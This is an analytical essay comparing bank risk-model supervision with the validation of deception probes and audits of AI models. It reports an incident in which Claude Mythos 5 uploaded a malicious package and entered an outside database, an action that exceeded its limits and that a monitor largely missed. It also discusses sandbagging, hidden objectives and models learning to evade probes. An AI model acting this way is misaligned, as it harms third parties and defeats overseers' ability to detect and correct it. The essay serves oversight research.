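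The 12% does not measure how far banks had understated their risk, because for some loan portfolios the inspectors could not reliably quantify the flaws and the ECB instead imposed a floor taken from the supervisors' own values. Some findings also came from unclear rules or from differences in how national supervisors had read them. Still, banks had been using these risk models to set their capital, and the faults were found only when inspectors went on site.

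Banks' internal validation, which should have caught many of these problems, was also weak. In a separate review of how 55 banks governed their risk models for loans, the ECB sent every bank a letter about practices that fell short of its expectations. It also made 45 formal findings, of which 14 concerned validation, more than any other subject. Two-thirds of the banks left their own risk estimates out of some internal processes, such as debt collection, where the ECB encourages their use. Risk models have generally improved since, but the ECB reports that later investigations still averaged 17 findings each, a third of them more severe. Validation was again among the most common categories.

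### Lighter guidance in the United States

American supervisors have recently moved towards giving banks more discretion. On April 17, 2026, three agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on how banks should manage the risk of relying on statistical models of all kinds. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not binding, and supervisors will not criticize a bank just for departing from it, although the agencies can still act against unlawful or unsafe practices.

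The central idea is "effective challenge", which means that the people who review a statistical model should have the expertise to find its faults, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to bring about changes. They should examine the model's design, compare its output with real outcomes and keep monitoring it in use. The Basel Committee demands a separate validation unit, but the Federal Reserve and the other agencies hold that quality depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank is organised. Validation generally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validating it if it takes precautions, such as limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

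In *Putting the Genie Back in the Bottle*, Kelly, a consultant and former senior regulator, welcomes the revision, arguing that it has ended box-ticking and that validators "now must" work out when a statistical model can be expected to perform well. That reading seems optimistic, because the revised text sets no enforceable standards.

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance because it is "novel and rapidly evolving", but they included other AI. A bank might reasonably treat a probe as covered because it is a statistical classifier, even though the language model it is applied to is excluded.

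### What an AI overseer would approve

Similarly, an AI overseer would need to approve a measurement procedure for a stated claim, not the AI model itself. A supervisor who approves a bond desk's risk model is not endorsing the bonds, and the risk model may later show, correctly, that the desk is dangerous. Likewise, the overseer's best reason to object to a release might come from a probe it approved.

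A developer might claim that deceptive replies in customer-support chats are no more common in its new AI model than in its last one. The procedure would specify how the developer samples the chats, which layer and tokens the probe reads, the probe's weights, the averaging rule and the threshold. It would also specify the planted lies used to measure the catch rate in both AI models, and the result that would count against the claim. The developer would have to file all this before seeing the results, because the threshold rule alone can change the catch rate a lot, as it did for the 2025 probe.

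Regulators would approve a measurement separately for each claim it supports, as they approve a bank's risk model separately for each trading desk. A probe that reliably detects lies an AI model was instructed to tell could count as evidence about those lies, but not about whether a model is hiding hazardous knowledge. In that setting, a probe of this kind scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The rule on nominations would also carry over, so the developer would list the settings in advance and could not drop one because of an unfavourable result.

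Under the Basel Committee's rules, banks may not use their main risk model for a risk factor with too few real prices. An overseer could treat kinds of deception with few known examples in a similar way. For instance, it could decline to accept a probe as evidence that a highly capable AI model is not lying strategically, because researchers have no confirmed cases on which to measure how often the probe misses such lying. The developer would need other evidence for that part of its safety argument.

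A large company could separate the roles fairly easily. One team would train the AI model, another would build the probe, and a third would validate the probe on planted lies that its builders had not seen. All three teams would still work for the same employer, as they do in a bank. A small developer might have to bring in an outside evaluator to do the validation.

The use requirement is harder to transfer. A developer could show that it trusts its probe by using it to choose transcripts for review or to decide whether to release an AI model. But if the developer also trained the AI model to lower the probe's score, the AI model might learn to keep deceiving while producing activations that the probe misses. Banks have a milder form of this problem, since traders can look for positions whose risk VaR misses. An overseer would therefore want to know every way the developer uses an approved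 probe, and would have good reason to withdraw credit from any probe used in training.

### Changes that would reopen the approval

A bank needs fresh approval before it makes a material change to how its risk model works or a material extension of the model to new portfolios or entities (ECB, 2026). For minor changes and extensions, it only has to notify the ECB. In March 2026 the European Banking Authority, which drafts detailed EU banking rules, proposed to classify fewer changes and extensions as material by relying more on numerical thresholds. According to RegAlert's summary, *Final Report on Draft RTS on Assessing Materiality of IRB Model Changes* (2026), prior approval would remain for fundamental changes to the definition of default, redeveloped risk models and new methods of quantifying risk.

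For activation-based evidence, the most frequent change would be a new checkpoint, a later saved copy of the AI model's weights. The same text then produces different activations. The three-activation probe described earlier, with weights (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and constant −0.5, gave the activations (2, −1, 0.5) a score of 0.6. If a new checkpoint turns the same text into (1.4, −1, 0.9), the score becomes

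1.12 − 0.3 − 0.36 − 0.5 = −0.04

With a threshold of 0.5, the probe no longer flags the text, although neither the probe nor the text has changed. Nobody can predict the size of such shifts from the amount of training, so the sensible way to test whether a change is material is to rerun the probe on a fixed set of planted lies. The developer notifies the overseer if the catch rate and false-positive rate stay within agreed margins, and applies for approval again if they don't.

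That test could fail after further training that affects honesty or concealment, which is when it matters most. In the UK AI Security Institute's experiments, the 2025 type of probe worked well on AI models that lied on instruction but did little better than guessing on ones trained to conceal a behaviour. A probe might therefore pass a rerun that uses instructed lies even though it had become useless for detecting the lies that matter. Such training should count as material even if the probe passes the rerun, and the developer would need new planted cases that resemble what the training could have taught.

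Retraining the probe changes the instrument but not the AI model, so a lower alarm rate may come from the new probe rather than from any change in behaviour. Running the old and new probes on the same activations addresses this problem. According to the ECB, one benefit of its recent reform is that banks no longer have to maintain two risk models in parallel while they wait for a decision. With a linear probe, though, a second score requires only one more weighted sum per token, so an overseer would have little reason to waive the comparison.

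Giving an AI model a new tool, such as a web browser or access to a company's files, is an extension in the ECB's terms. Developers might be inclined to treat it as no change because the weights and the probe stay the same, but the model now reads web pages and computer output as well as users' messages. They set the threshold on answers to ordinary requests, so they need to measure again, in the new setting, both the miss rate and the share of honest responses that exceed the threshold.

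### Approval times and release dates

Regulators approve banks' risk models slowly by the standards of AI development. According to the ECB's *Submitting requests related to internal models*, a bank should confirm its application date at least four months ahead and send a preliminary package at least two months ahead. When a bank proposes a material change to a model, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) takes up to four weeks to check the documents, then aims to decide within six months if it needs no further information. In a small British survey by the consultancy Grant Thornton, 78% of firms had taken more than 18 months to develop a risk model for loans and get it approved.

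Anthropic published its risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and its system card for Claude Mythos 5 in June. The ECB wants more notice than that before a bank applies. On the PRA's timetable, an application made in April would have led to a decision in November, after Anthropic had published system cards for two successors. If every checkpoint needed a new approval, the overseer would mostly be ruling on AI models that the developer had already replaced. Collecting a full year of test results on a single AI model would take even longer.

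The ECB has been trying to shorten its queue of requests for approval. In 2025 it carried out 74 on-site investigations of risk models, more than 90% of them prompted by such requests. Since October 1, 2026 a bank can put a material change to a loan risk model into use shortly after submitting a complete application, if its internal control function credibly confirms that the change meets the rules. The ECB expects the bank to be ready to make the change within three months of the decision. Until inspectors have examined the new risk model on site, the ECB applies a floor at 98% of the current risk weights. If a change would cut a bank's risk-weighted assets from €100 billion to €90 billion, the bank can at first reduce them only to €98 billion. For extensions the floor is 100%. The consultancy KPMG points out that a later inspection could still force a bank to reverse the change, and that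 the ECB has not defined the "sensitive cases" that must go through the older, slower procedure.

An AI overseer could copy this arrangement. A reading from a new checkpoint would count at once if the developer's validators confirmed the procedure, but only to keep or raise the current risk rating. The overseer would have to do its own check before the rating could be lowered. This would fit the pace of releases, but it would give less protection than it appears to, because keeping the old rating is cautious only if the new AI model is no more dangerous than the old one, and new AI models are usually more capable. The ECB also relaxed its procedure after years of inspections, which it believed had greatly improved banks' internal control functions.

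### Audit in developers' own frameworks

AI developers' published commitments include little of this. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of twelve developers on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, including the four not shown in the table (Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic and Naver).

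| Developer | Internal audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 50% | 10% |
| G42 | 25% | 90% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% |
| xAI | 10% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 50% |
| Cohere | 0% | 25% |
| Meta | 0% | 10% |

The higher scores for external audit mostly reflect checks on whether a developer follows its own policy. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, promises yearly compliance audits. Anthropic promised a review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor with that remit could confirm that a developer had run its deception probe on schedule without noticing that the code set the threshold wrongly. A validator would have to recompute the result, and developers' commitments to allow this are weaker. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 50% and OpenAI 25% for replication of capability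 tests by third parties, and noted that both companies reserved the decision for themselves. None of the twelve developers committed to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

These scores apply to documents, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The documents also change. In February 2025 xAI committed to external testing of its safeguards, and by August it had dropped the commitment. While Stelling and colleagues were writing, Anthropic issued a third version of its policy, removing a promise to pause unilaterally and explaining its reasons at length.

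Stelling and colleagues also calculated the score a developer would get by adopting the best existing commitment on every criterion. It would score 75% on governance, which includes audit, against a median of 20%, but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation. They suggest that governance may lag because companies have not adopted practices long familiar in banking and aviation, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. If so, a developer could set up a separate validation unit for its probes now, but the unit would still lack realistic planted cases for the lies that matter most.

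## Checking forecasts against outcomes

Supervisors use backtesting to keep checking a risk model after they approve it. They count the exceptions, which are days when the loss exceeded the reported VaR.

If a 99% VaR is accurate, each day has a 1% chance of being an exception, so a year of 250 trading days should have 2.5 of them on average. If the days are also independent, the count follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of exactly k exceptions is

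P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k)

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to pick k days out of 250. The chance of a year with no exceptions is 0.99^250, or 8.1%. The chance of exactly one is 250 × 0.01 × 0.99^249, or 20.5%. The chances for zero to four add up to 89.2%, so even an accurate risk model will have five or more exceptions in about one year out of nine.

The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* asks banks to count exceptions using both actual and hypothetical results. The actual result includes trades made during the day, which VaR does not cover, so it can produce an exception when nothing is wrong with the risk model. The hypothetical result is the change in value of last night's positions at today's prices. Only the larger count matters. Under the Committee's rules, a day also counts as an exception if the bank cannot compute its VaR or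 its profit and loss, so a bank cannot improve its record by losing data.

The number of days in the year when a bank's losses exceed its value-at-risk (VaR) forecast puts the bank in a green, amber or red zone and sets a multiplier for its capital calculation. In 1996 the lowest multiplier was three and applied to VaR, whereas the current one applies to a figure based on expected shortfall.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance if true coverage is 99% | Chance if true coverage is 97% |
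|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 1.50 | 89.2% | 12.8% |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 | 6.7% | 10.9% |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 | 2.7% | 13.8% |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 | 1.0% | 14.9% |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 | 0.3% | 14.0% |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 | 0.1% | 11.6% |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | 0.03% | 22.1% |

Coverage is the share of days on which the loss stays within the VaR. The amber zone starts at the number of exceptions that an accurate risk model would stay at or below at least 95% of the time. The start of the red zone is set the same way, using 99.99%. The multipliers also follow a rough calculation. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest coverage of 98% instead of 99%. If daily results follow a normal distribution, the 99% loss is about 1.13 times the 98% loss, so the multiplier rises from 1.50 to about 1.70. The Committee also allowed for extreme losses being more common than a normal distribution implies.

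### What one year can settle

Suppose a supervisor rejected every risk model with five or more exceptions. It would wrongly reject 10.8% of the accurate models and still accept 12.8% of those with only 97% coverage, which have three times as many exceptions as they should. Raising the cut-off to seven would reduce wrongful rejections to 1.4%, but 37.5% of the models with 97% coverage would pass. Of the models with 98% coverage, 43.9% would pass at a cut-off of five and 76.4% at seven.

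No single cut-off keeps both the risk of rejecting a good model and the risk of accepting a bad one low, so the Committee did not use one for the bank as a whole. In the amber zone, either a good or a bad model could plausibly produce the number of exceptions observed, and the supervisor should invite the bank to provide more information before acting. The Committee does set a hard but lenient limit for individual trading desks. A desk moves to the standardised approach if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level.

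More data would make the test more reliable. Over four years, or 1,000 days, an accurate risk model should have about 10 exceptions and one with 97% coverage about 30. A cut-off of 18 would then keep the chance of failing the accurate model and the chance of passing the other each at roughly 1%. But by then the bank would have changed its positions many times, and probably its risk model as well, so the result would not apply to what it currently uses.

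### Crises and slow outcomes

These probabilities assume that days are independent. In a crisis they aren't, because large price moves tend to follow one another and a VaR based on the past year adjusts slowly. Suppose daily results are normally distributed and their standard deviation suddenly doubles. The old VaR was 2.33 standard deviations from the average and is now only 1.16, so the daily chance of an exception rises from 1% to about 12%. If the VaR did not change, the bank could expect 2.4 exceptions in the next 20 trading days, about as many as in an ordinary year. The VaR does rise as new losses enter the 250-day history, but only gradually, because most of that history still comes from the calm period.

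Five exceptions in one month may reflect a single mistake about volatility. The same price moves also affect many banks on the same days, so a supervisor who finds 20 banks in the amber zone does not have 20 independent findings. A quiet year creates the opposite problem, which is harder to notice, by putting a bank in the green zone without testing how its risk model would do in a bad year.

Forecasts of loan losses take much longer to check. They usually cover a year, so collecting 250 separate outcomes would take 250 years. A bank has thousands of borrowers, but a recession pushes many of them into default together, so the number of years matters more than the number of loans. In the European Central Bank's example of a miscalculated default rate, seven years of lending produced seven yearly rates. Suppose a bank estimates a loss that it should exceed in only 1% of years. If the estimate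 is right, the bank has a 93% chance of going seven years without a larger loss. If larger losses actually occur in 5% of years, the chance is still 70%. The bank would need 59 years without a larger loss to rule out the 5% rate with 95% confidence.

### What an exception would be for an AI model

Claims about deception are closer to loan forecasts than to VaR, since the relevant outcomes are few and often come late. Developers would also have to restate these claims as forecasts before outcomes could test them. "We found no sign of deception" describes a past measurement, so no later event can contradict it. A forecast might be "fewer than one in 10,000 customer-support chats will contain a deliberate lie about refunds, and our probe will flag 95% of them." An overseer could then count each confirmed lie that the probe missed as an exception, and compare the share of lies missed with the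 5% that the forecast allows.

Incidents are the obvious place to look for exceptions. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In the worst of the four, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one leaked login details that the model used to enter a security company's database.

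Anthropic says its pre-release auditing had not warned it of misalignment this severe. Its system cards had reported milder signs, such as reckless actions in earlier cards and internal evidence of "awareness" in the June card for Mythos 5. But these were observations about particular episodes, and they stated no rate that could be checked against the incidents.

The activation readings in the September assessment come from the investigation afterwards. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic applied a natural language autoencoder to the 234 actions where it said so. In 44 of them (19%), the tool's descriptions of the activations indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. A second tool found slightly more signs of uncertainty in passages calling the environment simulated than in comparable passages (11.6% against 8.2%). Anthropic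 calls these results inconclusive on their own and trusts the AI model's written reasoning and answers to questions more. An overseer interpreting the 19% would want to know how often the same signal appears when the environment really is simulated, but the assessment doesn't include that rate.

The incidents were also hard to count. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which staff found only while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator. That set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. A bank's trading losses appear in its accounts even if nobody looks for them, but the number of known incidents depends on how thoroughly the developer searches.

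Even after finding the first three incidents, Anthropic took some time to classify them. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude appeared to believe that its targets were part of the exercise. About six weeks later, after questioning the AI models and replaying edited versions of the transcripts, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. An overseer counting only alignment failures would have recorded none of these incidents in July.

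The flaw that causes an incident can also keep it from being counted. When Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the AI model's written claims about a simulation led the monitor to treat the actions as causing no real harm. It flagged about half when the written reasoning was removed. METR (2026) had already questioned the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment when it reviewed the company's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. It pointed to minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed and suspected that there was more.

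Deception is even harder to check, because a successful lie may leave no evidence. Seth and Sankarapu's argument about behavioural tests also applies to incident records. For a bank, a year without exceptions is informative. Its probability is 8.1% if the VaR has 99% coverage and 0.6% if it has 98%, so it is about 13 times as likely under the accurate risk model. But a year without a confirmed lie is about equally likely for an honest AI model and for one that lies only when nobody will find out, so the overseer learns almost nothing from it.

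Exceptions are also less useful for repairing AI models than for repairing bank risk models. The Risk.net article *When AI models malfunction, address the problem not the math* points out that a bank whose VaR fails can trace the fault to a component, such as an out-of-date price series, and fix it. The Basel Committee requires banks to document an explanation for every exception. Anthropic searched its training data for the cause of the biased reasoning and found no definitive one, though it concluded that removing some alignment training had probably contributed.

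### Auditing games

Safety assessments can be tested on planted flaws even without a record of real outcomes, because the people who planted the flaws know the right answers. In an auditing game, one group trains an AI model to have a hidden flaw, and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. A missed flaw is the equivalent of an exception in a bank's backtest.

Anthropic ran an early game of this kind in 2025, using an AI model with a hidden objective of getting high scores from the programs that grade answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Seth and Sankarapu cite the game as evidence for internal access, because the teams with tools for reading activations did much better than the team without access to the training data. But the teams with those tools could also see the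 training data, and four teams are too few to separate the value of one from the value of the other.

The UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran a harder game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test to conceal an ability. A red team of three or four people prepared five AI models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless. The red team could also add distracting habits, such as using double negatives or switching languages. A blue team of similar size then had 160 person-hours to identify the two sandbagging models using transcripts, prompting and deception probes.

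The blue team classified one of the five AI models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and accused all three harmless models. The probes correctly warned about one sandbagger on many tests, which was better than the methods based on text alone, but the double negatives also triggered them. The blue team had trouble calibrating the probes and did not know how much to trust them.

In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the AI models. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance, which exposed the one the team had missed. But the same training sometimes improved the harmless AI models too, and the blue team ended up classifying two of the five models correctly, the same score it would have got by accusing all five. Taylor and colleagues do not estimate a detection rate from these results because they had one blue team and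 ten AI models, including those in a trial round.

Auditors do better against flaws that nobody has trained the AI model to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own audit on two harmless AI models and three trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal it. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and accused neither of the harmless models. The researchers conclude that the audit would probably notice if current Claude models were openly trying to sabotage Anthropic. That assurance is useful but narrow, because it does not cover models that hide their sabotage.

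AuditBench has enough AI models to compare methods. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. They instilled each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing the AI model as having it. They then trained each version not to confess, using a weaker and a stronger form of training, which gave 56 AI models. An automated investigator made 16 attempts to identify each model's behaviour with each set of tools. An attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

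With an ordinary chat window, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which read no activations, raised this to 58.0%. It had a second AI model write many varied passages for the target to continue as plain text, outside the chat format. Tools that read or changed activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on AI models trained on documents and only weakly trained against confession. On those trained more strongly against confession, the same tools lowered success by almost four percentage points. Steering towards honesty reduced success the most, to 22.3% overall, partly because the steered AI models confessed to faults they did not have, which the investigator then pursued.

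Internal access made a large difference in some cases. One AI model was subtly hostile to AI regulation. The investigator noticed this in one of 16 attempts by chat, eight with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with a tool that answers questions about activations, but two of the text-based tools reached 15. Anthropic had also trained a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive, which produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Descriptions of activations helped auditors find that motive. These results are a reasonable case for giving auditors internal tools, but they don't support ranking an internal reading above a good behavioural test.

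### How many planted cases are enough

Suppose a probe catches every one of n planted lies. If its true miss rate is m and the cases are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − m)^n. The largest miss rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − m)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − m) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small m, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, so

m ≈ 3/n

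If a developer checks 300 cases and finds no misses, the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate is 1%. A year of value-at-risk (VaR) results is slightly too short to establish the same bound, because a model with a true miss rate of 1% still has an 8.1% chance of no misses in 250 days. A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of cases. For 300 cases that is 1.6%, and the developer would need about 470 cases with only one miss to get back to 1%.

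The approximation is poor for very small samples, but the exact formula still works. Treutlein and colleagues' audit caught three saboteurs out of three, and for n = 3 the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%. An audit that misses more than half of such saboteurs could still have caught all three.

An overseer could also use the zones. If a developer claims that its probe misses 1% of lies and an outside evaluator tests it on 300 independent planted lies, the Basel Committee's 95% and 99.99% rules would start the amber zone at six misses and the red zone at 11. The test would still be weak at detecting moderate errors, as it is for banks. A probe that really missed 3% of the lies would stay in the green zone in about one test in nine.

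Independence is the difficult condition. A developer can produce 300 lies in an afternoon by taking 30 scenarios and writing ten versions of each, changing the names and the wording. If the probe recognises one version it will probably recognise the others, and if it misses one it may miss all ten. A standard correction for groups of k related cases, where r is the correlation within a group, is

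effective n = n / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With n = 300, k = 10 and r = 0.5, the effective number is about 55, and the bound rises from 1% to 5.5%. If the ten versions always succeed or fail together, only the 30 scenarios count and the bound is about 10%. Anthropic likewise notes that asking Mythos 5 for more samples from the same actions would hardly improve precision, because the answers are highly correlated.

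The choice of what counts as one case can change the result by a factor of more than 50. If an audit succeeded in all 16 attempts on each of the 56 AuditBench AI models, counting the 896 attempts as independent would give an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. Counting AI models would give about 5%, and counting the 14 behaviours would give about 19%. The 19% figure is the relevant one if the overseer is worried about a behaviour that nobody has planted yet. A developer should therefore state before the test what it will count as one case.

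Auditing whole AI models by hand also takes a lot of time. The blue team in the sandbagging game spent 160 person-hours on five models in the first phase, or 32 hours each. At that pace, 300 models would take 9,600 hours, more than five years of full-time work for one person. Automated investigators make it practical to audit large numbers of models, but the miss rate then depends on the investigator as well as the tool. In two-thirds of the AuditBench attempts where the basic text-continuation tool was available, the investigator never used it.

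### Planted flaws and natural ones

The bound applies to flaws like the ones in the test. Researchers usually plant a flaw by briefly training an existing AI model on a narrow set of examples, whereas a natural flaw would emerge from the main training, mixed with everything else the model learned. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 AI models with planted behaviours and found that narrow training leaves marks in the activations that make the planted behaviour unusually easy to find.

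*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the method of planting a behaviour affects whether internal tools can detect it. The researchers used seven training methods to give small AI models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that AI models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tried four internal tools on them. The tools' success still varied widely. The most realistic method, which works the quirk into the AI model's original training data, often produced quirks that were harder to read. Copying a quirk by training a fresh AI model on another's answers usually made the quirk much harder to read. These results suggest that miss rates measured on ordinary planted cases are too low.

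Tests on planted behaviours can also be biased in the other direction. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out in *How to train your model organism* that crude planting can damage an AI model's general abilities, which can make some tools look worse than they are. They retrained 80 published AI models with a gentler method. The logit lens, a tool that translates activations from an intermediate layer directly into likely words, improved most on the AI models whose general abilities had recovered most. An overseer therefore cannot correct for artificial planting by adding a fixed margin to the miss rate, because the direction of the error depends on the tool and the training method. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which evaluates explanations of AI behaviour, also treats it as unclear whether a tool's gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

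When researchers plant cases of deception to test a probe, even their labels may be wrong. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) is mainly about strategic deception, where an AI model tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. Researchers can train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, but the model may have learned only a reflex, with no aim of misleading anyone. A model that lies because the prompt describes a deceptive character may be playing a role. In other cases the prompt may change what the model believes, so that a statement researchers have labelled a lie is sincere. If a probe flags nothing in these cases, researchers cannot be confident whether it has missed a deception. Smith and colleagues argue that training models to deceive in this way does not make up for the lack of confirmed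 cases, since researchers still have to establish what the model believes and wants.

For simpler flaws, the labels are usually clear, and an overseer can at least ask for variety. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing auditing tools on AI models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which way produces flaws most like those that will arise naturally. Reporting results for the worst group separately, instead of relying on an average, would also be sensible. In AuditBench, the tools' average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, which were trained on example conversations and strongly trained not to confess.

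## Whether the measured AI model is the one in use

A bank usually values its positions in two ways. The trading desk uses detailed pricing software, which also produces the bank's reported profits and losses. The risk model must revalue every position under hundreds of scenarios, so it often uses simpler formulas and omits some risk factors. Its forecast may therefore be sound for a simplified portfolio that the bank does not hold. Suppose a desk owns corporate bonds and its risk model tracks only the general level of interest rates. In a year when investors do not worry about the companies' credit, losses stay within the VaR and backtesting reveals no problem.

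A developer has the same problem if it probes one copy of an AI model and serves customers with another.

### The attribution test

The Basel Committee has banks compare the two valuations, desk by desk, in the profit-and-loss attribution test. Each day the bank computes two versions of the hypothetical result used in backtesting, one with the desk's pricing software and one with the risk model's formulas. It then uses two statistics to compare the two series over the latest 250 days.

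The Spearman correlation measures whether both series put the days in the same order. The bank ranks the days from worst to best in each series and computes the correlation between the ranks. If no two days tie, this is

Spearman = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a day's two ranks and n is 250. Identical orders give 1 and unrelated orders give about 0.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance compares how the results in the two series are distributed, without matching them day by day. For each amount x, the bank works out the share of days in each series with a result of x or less. The KS distance is the largest gap between the two shares at any x. Each day counts for 0.004, so a distance of 0.12 means that the series differ by 30 days at the x where the gap is largest.

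| Zone | Spearman correlation | KS distance | Consequence for the desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | above 0.80, and | below 0.09 | Keeps its risk model |
| Amber | neither green nor red | neither green nor red | Keeps its risk model, with a capital surcharge |
| Red | below 0.70, or | above 0.12 | Moves to the standardised approach |

A desk that needs 6 units of capital under its risk model and 10 under the standardised approach would have to hold 4 more after a red result. It can return to the risk model only when its test result is green again and its backtesting record for the past 12 months is within the limits.

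The two statistics catch different errors. A risk model that halved every gain and loss would have a perfect Spearman correlation, but if results follow a normal distribution, its KS distance would be about 0.16, which is in the red zone. A model that understated every gain and loss by 20% can pass, because its KS distance would be only about 0.05. The desk would then average about eight exceptions a year at the 99% level instead of 2.5, which would usually keep it within the limit of 12.

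A good risk model can also fail. Suppose a desk's daily results have a standard deviation of $10 million, and the risk model's valuations differ from the desk's by random errors of about $1 million. The Spearman correlation is about 0.99. If the desk hedges until the standard deviation falls to $1 million, the same errors reduce the correlation to about 0.69, and the result turns red even though the desk is safer and the risk model is no worse.

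Regulators have become wary of the thresholds. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) notes that several desks have had difficulty passing, possibly for reasons other than flaws in their risk models. It would use the test only for monitoring until the end of 2029. The PRA's *CP9/26* (2026) proposes three years of monitoring in Britain instead of one, partly because firms doubt that the test always distinguishes good alignment from poor. The American agencies' March 2026 proposal also attaches no automatic consequences to the test for the first three years, according to *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), a memo by the law firm Simpson Thacher. *The Basel endgame*, a commentary by the software vendor ActiveViam, reports that the proposal drops the Spearman correlation. The commentary links the changes to complaints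 about hedges that span several desks.

### How the audited copy and the serving system can differ

A developer may have probed an earlier checkpoint than the one it serves. It may also serve the AI model at lower numerical precision to save money, for example by storing each weight in 4 or 8 bits instead of 16. The serving system may add a system prompt (standing instructions that the customer usually does not see), give the AI model tools, or filter some requests and replies. A change in checkpoint, precision, system prompt or tools can shift the probe's scores. A filter on replies changes what reaches the customer but not the activations that produced the replies.

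Mismatches do occur in commercial services. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study in which 11 of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models gave outputs statistically incompatible with Meta's weights. Companies that host someone else's AI model have a financial motive to serve a cheaper version, but a developer can also accidentally serve its own model incorrectly. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. The fault kept the serving system from choosing the most likely next tokens, so some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

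The inputs can also differ between testing and use. The bank's test uses the desk's real positions and real price moves, but a developer's test prompts may be shorter and tidier than customers' requests, or easier to recognise as tests. An AI model that detects a test may behave differently. Proof that the tested and deployed models use the same weights would not solve that problem.

### An attribution test for a probe

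In an example with invented numbers, a developer takes 245 conversations from ordinary use and adds five that contain planted lies. It runs each transcript through the audit copy and through the serving system, with the serving system's usual instructions and tools, and records the probe's score both times. Both systems have to read the same text because the scores would differ partly by chance if each wrote its own answer.

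Suppose the serving system's longer system prompt lowers every score by 0.4 standard deviations. The scores stay in the same order, so the Spearman correlation is 1, but the KS distance is about 0.16 if the scores are roughly normal. The red result would be a useful warning, because if the developer kept the old threshold, a probe that caught 95% of lies in the audit copy would catch only about 89% in the serving system, assuming scores for lies have the same spread.

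Now suppose the 245 ordinary conversations score the same in both systems, but the five lies fall from the top of the ranking to the middle. The probe no longer catches any of them. The Spearman correlation is still 0.97 and the KS distance is 5 × 0.004 = 0.02, so the result is well within the green zone.

The bank's thresholds are therefore unsuitable for a rare property unless the developer also compares the catch rate in both systems on a separate batch of several hundred planted lies. If nearly all the ordinary conversations are honest, their scores may vary so little that the correlation mostly reflects noise, as with a well-hedged trading desk.

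If the systems agreed on both batches, an overseer could reasonably apply the audit's results to the serving system for similar inputs. Agreement would not show that the probe detects deception, since the probe could make the same mistakes in both systems. It also would not show that the weights were identical, because a slightly altered AI model might produce almost the same scores.

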